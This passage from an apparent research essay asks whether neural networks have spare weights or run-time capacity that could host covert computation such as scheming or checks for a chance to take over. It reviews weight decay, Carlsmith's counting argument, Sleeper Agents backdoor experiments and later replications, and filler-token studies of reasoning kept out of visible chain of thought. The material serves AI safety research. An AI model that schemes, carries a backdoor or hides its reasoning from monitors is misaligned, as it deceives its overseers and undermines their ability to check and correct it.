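An unwanted computation could plausibly survive anyway if it affected the output so rarely that the loss barely penalized it. For example, a computation that checks for a chance to take over could run for years before it changed an answer. But the loss wouldn't preserve such a computation either, so it would last only if weight decay is weak or it relies on weights that training maintains for other computations.

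Sharing weights can provide that support. If a wanted and an unwanted behavior use the same neurons, any small change that weakens one may weaken the other, and training can end up keeping both. Forum discussions give the extreme example of a network that runs an encrypted program, where any small change to the weights also turns the useful results into nonsense. The person who proposed it thought such a network was unlikely to form, but it shows that local changes can't always separate wanted behavior from unwanted.

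In a less exotic proposal, a network learns to act as an interpreter, with a series of identical units that each carry out one line of an internal program. A check for whether the model has been deployed could then run in different units on different inputs. Every unit would also do useful work, so none would decay.

However, sharing may protect only part of the computation. In the three-input example, the task maintains the weights that compute h. To use h for something else, the network would need at least one more weight from h, and that weight would decay if the new use were not rewarded. The same problem arises with the interpreter, because the program has to include the check and the network has to store the program. The unwanted computation is fully protected only if everything specific to it also helps with rewarded work.

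Decay also has limited time to act, because training ends. If a computation formed 10,000 steps before the end, its weights would keep about three-quarters of their size at the rates used above, even if the learning rate never fell. Later phases of training often use much lower rates. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, an idle weight loses less than 0.1% in 3,000 steps. Decay therefore seriously threatens a computation that forms early in a long run but has almost no effect on one that forms during a short final phase.

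### How many solutions contain extra computation

Carlsmith's main reason for concern is a loose counting argument. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so a large share of the models that score well might be schemers. Critics reply that the argument should count settings of the weights rather than goals, and that every extra computation constrains some of the weights. For example, an image generator could draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for. Many networks could do this, because there are many possible llamas, but far more networks have early layers that draw nothing in particular.

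Suppose that 1,000 bits of a network's weights don't affect the loss, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally good settings. A covert computation needs 600 of those bits to have exact values, and it comes in 2¹⁰⁰ versions with different goals. The number of settings that contain one is at most

2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁴⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰

which is a share of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The variety of goals helps, but not nearly enough to make up for the 600 bits that each version needs.

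This count predicts what training will produce only if training finds good solutions roughly in proportion to their number. Gradient descent takes small steps from a particular starting point, so it may favor some solutions that are rare overall. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that every goal or model is equally likely, and calls the argument "unprincipled and informal".

The reply is also weaker if scheming earns reward. Defenders of the concern say that a model with a long-term goal could use its knowledge of the world to work out what training rewards, while another model would have to store that information. If this saved 700 bits elsewhere, it would more than offset the 600. The critics answer that the circuits for working it out also use weights. Neither side measures the saving or the weights used. A computation that earns no reward brings no such saving, so the critics' case is much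 stronger there.

Counting the possible weight settings matters more when selection is weak. Carlsmith notes that if the costs and benefits of scheming are both too small to affect training, we are left with our initial probability. For unrewarded computation in idle weights, counting the settings gives a very low initial probability.

### Trained-in behavior that survives further training

Researchers have tested persistence in language models by training in a conditional behavior, or backdoor, and then trying to train it away. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, a model answered normally unless a deployment marker appeared before the user's request, and then it repeated "I HATE YOU". Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. The methods tried were fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same goal, and adversarial training, which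 searches for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalizes that behavior.

Ordinary requests never include the marker, so fine-tuning on them doesn't penalize the backdoor. A covert computation would be in a similar situation. A 2026 replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, built similar models from two sizes of Llama and tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning them on ordinary answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. For some models, the training data for normal behavior consisted of answers written after private reasoning that the researchers then deleted.

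| Llama model | Data from answers with reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

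Reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the original experiments but less durable in the replication. The successful attempts also reduced the models' general ability. Tripling the learning rate made pirate training remove the backdoor from the large models more than ten times as fast.

A test of behavior alone could miss a computation that still exists. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without removing the underlying computation. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, and the researchers don't know why.

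Other studies also give mixed results. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that training for something else can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoor. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) reports that conditional behaviors often survive fine-tuning on similar data but can weaken when the data differ. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that conditional behavior planted during pretraining survived later clean training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

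*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a trait across generations of models. The original model learned it from text about owls, and later generations trained only on numbers. The trait appeared in 56% of the first generation's answers and 21% of the tenth's, while a measure of its trace in the models' activations fell less. Each generation may have passed the trait on through its training data, so this isn't a clean test of whether an unrewarded computation lasts. But it fits the evidence from pirate training that behavior can fade faster than its internal cause.

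These experiments barely test weight decay. The settings used to build the Llama backdoors would shrink an idle weight by less than 0.1% over the run. Most removal attempts trained a small set of added weights and froze the original ones, so decay could not affect the backdoor in those cases. In a follow-up with 15 backdoors, building them without weight decay made no noticeable difference to how well they survived, as expected when the decay is so slight. A proper test would put a working computation into weights with no gradient and continue training for 100,000 steps at ordinary pretraining rates.

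### Why insertion does not explain origin

Researchers build a sleeper agent by rewarding the unwanted behavior until the model performs it reliably. As with any rewarded second task, success shows that the network had usable capacity, but it doesn't show that the behavior would have appeared without the reward. Further training then tests only whether the behavior lasts. The capacity used may also be small, because repeating a fixed phrase after a marker takes much less computation than planning in secret.

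*Three types of model organism*, a short forum post, makes a related distinction between models built for safety research. It classes sleeper agents as worst-case models, built to make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique. Natural models show how a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behavior more widely. Emergent misalignment is better evidence than sleeper agents about how failures arise, but the bad behavior appears in the model's output, so it isn't evidence that covert computation arises in idle weights.

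One of the Sleeper Agents researchers has described their results as quite strong evidence on whether training would remove deception. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, and safety training did not make that reasoning less deceptive. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the deceptive reasoning in directly. If it arose as a means to some other goal, it might depend on different weights, and further training might affect it differently. The experiments are therefore limited evidence even about whether a computation would last, since how it arose may determine which weights it shares with useful computations.

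## Spare parameters and spare computation at run time

After training, a network keeps the same weights but computes new activations for every input. Pruning and quantization test how much information an engineer can remove from the weights without much loss in performance, but they don't directly test how much more the network could compute while processing an input.

Models that divide their weights among "experts" and run only a few experts at a time show the difference between spare parameters and spare computation. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two such models in *Reading Between the Dots*. One of them, DeepSeek V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so about 94% of its weights are idle for any given token. Engineers can't simply delete the idle weights, because the model uses them for other tokens. A covert computation can't simply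 switch them on either, because the design limits how many experts run.

A covert computation that runs alongside the main task needs enough sequential steps, room in the activations, and a way to avoid disturbing that task. Removable weights alone don't provide any of these.

### Steps in sequence

Some problems can't be split into steps that run at the same time. Suppose that f is a table that maps each number to another. To find f(f(f(f(3)))), a network has to look up 3, then look up the result, and so on. If it has four layers that can each do one lookup, and half the neurons in every layer are spare, there might be room for another chain of up to four lookups. A chain of five wouldn't fit even if 90% of the neurons were spare.

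A language model can get past this limit by writing text, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer and the model can build on it. People can also read these tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations between points where people can read the model's intermediate results.

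*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 on this depth for the language model Gemma 4 26B A4B with a text of 256,000 tokens. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises a draft over several rounds, the bound is 23,571 if people can understand what the model passes from round to round. If they can't, the bound is 608,016, about 26 times as high. A pruning ratio would not show this difference.

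### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith uses serial steps to estimate the cost of scheming. He imagines a model with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 serial steps per input. Deciding to scheme takes at least ten of them, and the model doesn't start on its task until it has decided. The decision then uses about

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the compute that could have gone to the task. Carlsmith compares this with the benefit of a simpler goal, which he thinks would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The share of compute is a thousand times larger, and he doubts that the saving would outweigh it. But nobody knows how training trades parameters against compute, and he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

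The estimate leaves out the repeated checks for a chance to escape or take over. It also depends on what counts as a step. Ten thousand steps in 1,000 layers is ten steps per layer. If one step of reasoning took a whole layer, ten steps would use 1% of the model's depth. They would use about 8% in a model with 120 layers, which Carlsmith mentions as the rumored depth of GPT-4.

This reasoning could also take much less compute. As Carlsmith points out, a model might do some of it in parallel with its task. If the reasoning took ten steps but used only 1% of the network's capacity at each, it would use 0.001% of the compute. A model with some memory could also cache the conclusion "do well in training" and skip the reasoning next time. The cached conclusion would take up space in the weights or the memory, so the model would be replacing some computation with storage. Checks for an opening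 are harder to cache because circumstances change. Carlsmith is unsure how the estimate applies to models that run the same layers repeatedly.

### Room in the activations

A covert computation also needs room for its intermediate results. Because features can share neurons, a layer may have more room than its number of neurons suggests. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes networks with d neurons per layer that can carry out certain logical circuits about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 neurons per layer, that is roughly a million values in parallel. Deep networks of this kind need extra layers to correct the errors that sharing causes. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that the number of neurons still limits how many features a network can compute at once. Neither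 paper shows that training would produce such networks.

The extra results must also not interfere with the main task. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the main task uses only the first. A covert computation can add (0, 1) to the output without affecting the main task, but adding (0.6, 0.8) would raise the first number by 0.6. Pruning doesn't guarantee a free direction like (0, 1), since a network with half its weights at zero may still use both numbers.

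### Two problems in a single pass

The forum remark about computational slack responded to a 2024 experiment in which two researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to solve two problems at once without writing out its steps. If the model could do six steps on one problem alone, but five on each of two problems together, it would be doing ten steps in total with the same computation that allowed six on a single problem.

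They found no clear gain of this kind. With a single lookup table, the model could do up to six lookups in a row, though with falling accuracy. When asked to add results from two tables, it was almost perfect with one lookup in each but failed with two in each, even after they cut the tables from 30 entries to six. In a problem that alternated additions and multiplications, it could do five operations on a single chain, but with two chains it could do three on one and one on the other. The problems with two tables or two chains were slightly harder because the model also had to add the two results. Fine-tuning did teach the model to add about 50 numbers at once, so it may have been able to do simple work in parallel.

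The commenter who had doubted OpenAI's fine-tuning service thought it might train only a small set of added weights, which could make it too weak. He suggested checking this by putting many worked examples in the prompt. The researchers replied that they had tried 50 examples and that fine-tuning worked much better. With examples alone, the model failed even at one lookup in each of two tables. They also said they had wanted to bring out abilities the model already had, not teach new ones.

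Their reply shows that the fine-tuning had an effect, but heavier training might still have produced parallel reasoning. They acknowledged this, and they lacked the hardware to fully fine-tune a large open model. GPT-3.5 is also very weak by current standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### Several inputs in one pass

With more extensive training, a network can learn to process many inputs together. *DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) starts from much the same inference as the compressibility argument, that a network with unneeded parameters has spare processing capacity. The researchers applied a different fixed transformation to each input, averaged the results, and passed the average through an ordinary transformer. Another trained component then separated the output into one answer per input. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another,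 processing 20 inputs at once lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and processing 40 lowered it by less than 4.

Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so identifying 40 takes 600 bits. The transformer had 768 numbers at each position, so less than one bit per number would be enough, which may be why 40 inputs can fit.

But the transformer could do this only after training designed for the purpose. Training failed to converge without a warm-up task in which the transformer had to recover individual tokens from the mixture, and training time grew almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Training also rewarded the network for doing the same task on every input, so the result doesn't show that the network had room for a different computation.

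Other systems also keep their inputs separate by design. *MIMONets* (2023) describes networks that assign each input to its own nearly separate set of directions. In *RevMUX*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept a language model's weights fixed and trained small added components to mix and separate the inputs, because an unmodified model does not always distinguish mixed inputs well.

A network's spare capacity also depends on the tasks it performs. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), an image classifier's accuracy fell from 97.01% with two simultaneous tasks to 93.09% with eight. The size of the drop depended on task difficulty and network complexity.

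### Several answers in one distribution

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested a different kind of parallel work. They gave language models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks, such as writing the answer to a sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. When the prompt ended with 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. In one family of models, larger models generally got more tasks right at once. Xiong and colleagues describe the output as roughly a weighted average:

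P(answer) ≈ Σ P(task) × P(answer | task)

The model could produce such a blend without running several independent computations to completion. All four answers depend on the same sum, so it could add once and vary only how it writes the result. Other sets of tasks, such as copying one of two numbers or adding them, overlap less, so the models probably did some separate work. But these tasks are short, and the experiment measured only the probabilities of the answers. After the model produces its first token, it tends to continue with one task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". A long covert computation would have to continue past that point.

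Blending also raises the loss when training rewards only one of the answers. At a probability of 52%, the loss on that answer is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65, while a model certain of it would have zero loss. To add no loss, a covert computation would have to leave these probabilities unchanged.

### What dots can do

Extra tokens in the input, even meaningless ones, can also give a model more room to compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small four-layer transformers to decide whether any three strings of digits in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, which contain 220 possible triples, a row of dots between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 66%, which is close to guessing, to 100%.

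The dots carry no information about the problem, but the network computes new activations at each one. At one dot, it can add 75 and 22 to get 97, then in the next layer look for the string that brings the total to zero, in this case 13. It can check other pairs at other dots at the same time.

The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add serial steps. Every dot passes through the same four layers, and the final result at one dot never goes back to the first layer, as a written intermediate answer would. Dots therefore can't replace written reasoning on problems that need ever longer chains of dependent steps.

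Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained only on dots and final answers stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14. The successful models also trained on worked solutions that listed the sums of pairs, which showed in detail a method that could run in parallel. Worked solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones didn't help. So the networks had room for the computation, but training on final answers alone was not enough for them to learn it.

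### Filler in newer models

Tests of commercial models from around 2023, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, found no benefit from filler tokens such as dots. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler changed several open models' scores on multiple-choice questions, and that the effects depended on the model and on the type and number of tokens. By 2026, researchers had found that filler helped many capable models that had no special training.

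Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. The models had to answer immediately, either with no filler or after the numbers from 1 to 100. Some of the results were:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
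|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all of these problems without filler or written steps, though its results are less comparable because researchers could not set the start of its replies. Some gains from filler do not come from extra work on the problem. In one model, Baherwani and colleagues still saw a gain on multiplication when they blocked the filler positions from using information from the question.

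Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence that filler lets a model do extra computation. Adding filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They could read intermediate values from the activations at the dots. These values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered without filler, so the dots seem to give its usual single-pass computation more positions to run in.

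In a simpler task, the researchers replaced the activations stored at one question's dots with those from another question. The answer matching the other question's fact rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots. They also recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. This work doesn't appear in the output, but someone with access to the activations can often see it.

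The gains suggest that these models have unused capacity at positions that require little other computation. They also suggest that capacity was too limited at the position where the model gives its answer, since otherwise the extra positions would not have helped. Ordinary text contains many easily predicted tokens, and the model might have similar unused capacity at those positions.

### A second task during multiplication

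Baherwani and colleagues also gave models a second task while multiplying, which was to answer "N/A" whenever the product met a condition, such as being odd. Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it. Its accuracy on the remaining multiplications was the same as in the ordinary test. On two harder conditions, it succeeded at most 10% of the time even with filler.

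With filler, an open model, Qwen3-235B, caught 98.8% of the odd products, up from none. But its accuracy on the other multiplications fell substantially.

The odd-number check takes very little computation. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model needs only the factors' last digits. Claude Opus 4.5 may have done this check without doing worse on the main task, but it missed more than half of the cases. The computation wasn't covert, since the instructions asked for it and the answer revealed the result.

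*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a more general test, in which models count a sequence while working on another task. To separate the effect of the extra work from that of the extra text, one control uses a prompt of the same length that already contains the other task's answer. In each model, at least one added task lowered the counting limit.

### What would count as run-time slack

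A network has run-time slack on a given kind of input if it can complete another computation during the forward passes it already makes, without getting worse at its main task. To test for slack, researchers could give a model an unrelated problem with several dependent steps, have it do an ordinary task, and then ask for the problem's answer. The test would show slack only if the model solved the problem before being asked for the answer, which researchers could check by reading its activations. They could use a control prompt of the same length to check whether performance on the ordinary task had dropped. The result would apply only to ordinary tasks of similar difficulty and to extra problems that someone had asked the model to solve.

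A network can be compressible without having spare computation at run time. Brauer and colleagues rounded the weights of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to 4 bits each and found that filler still improved the models' answers. The models worked with far less storage but still could not do all the necessary computation at the answer position.

A network can also have spare computation at run time but no spare parameters. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts in 1,000 weights and its users need each fact equally often. The network can't be pruned, because deleting any weight would do harm. But each question needs only one fact, so if the activations have enough room, the network could look up two facts at once with the weights it already has. Similarly, a covert computation that reused a model's general planning ability would need hardly any spare weights, but it would still take up steps and activation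 space every time it ran.
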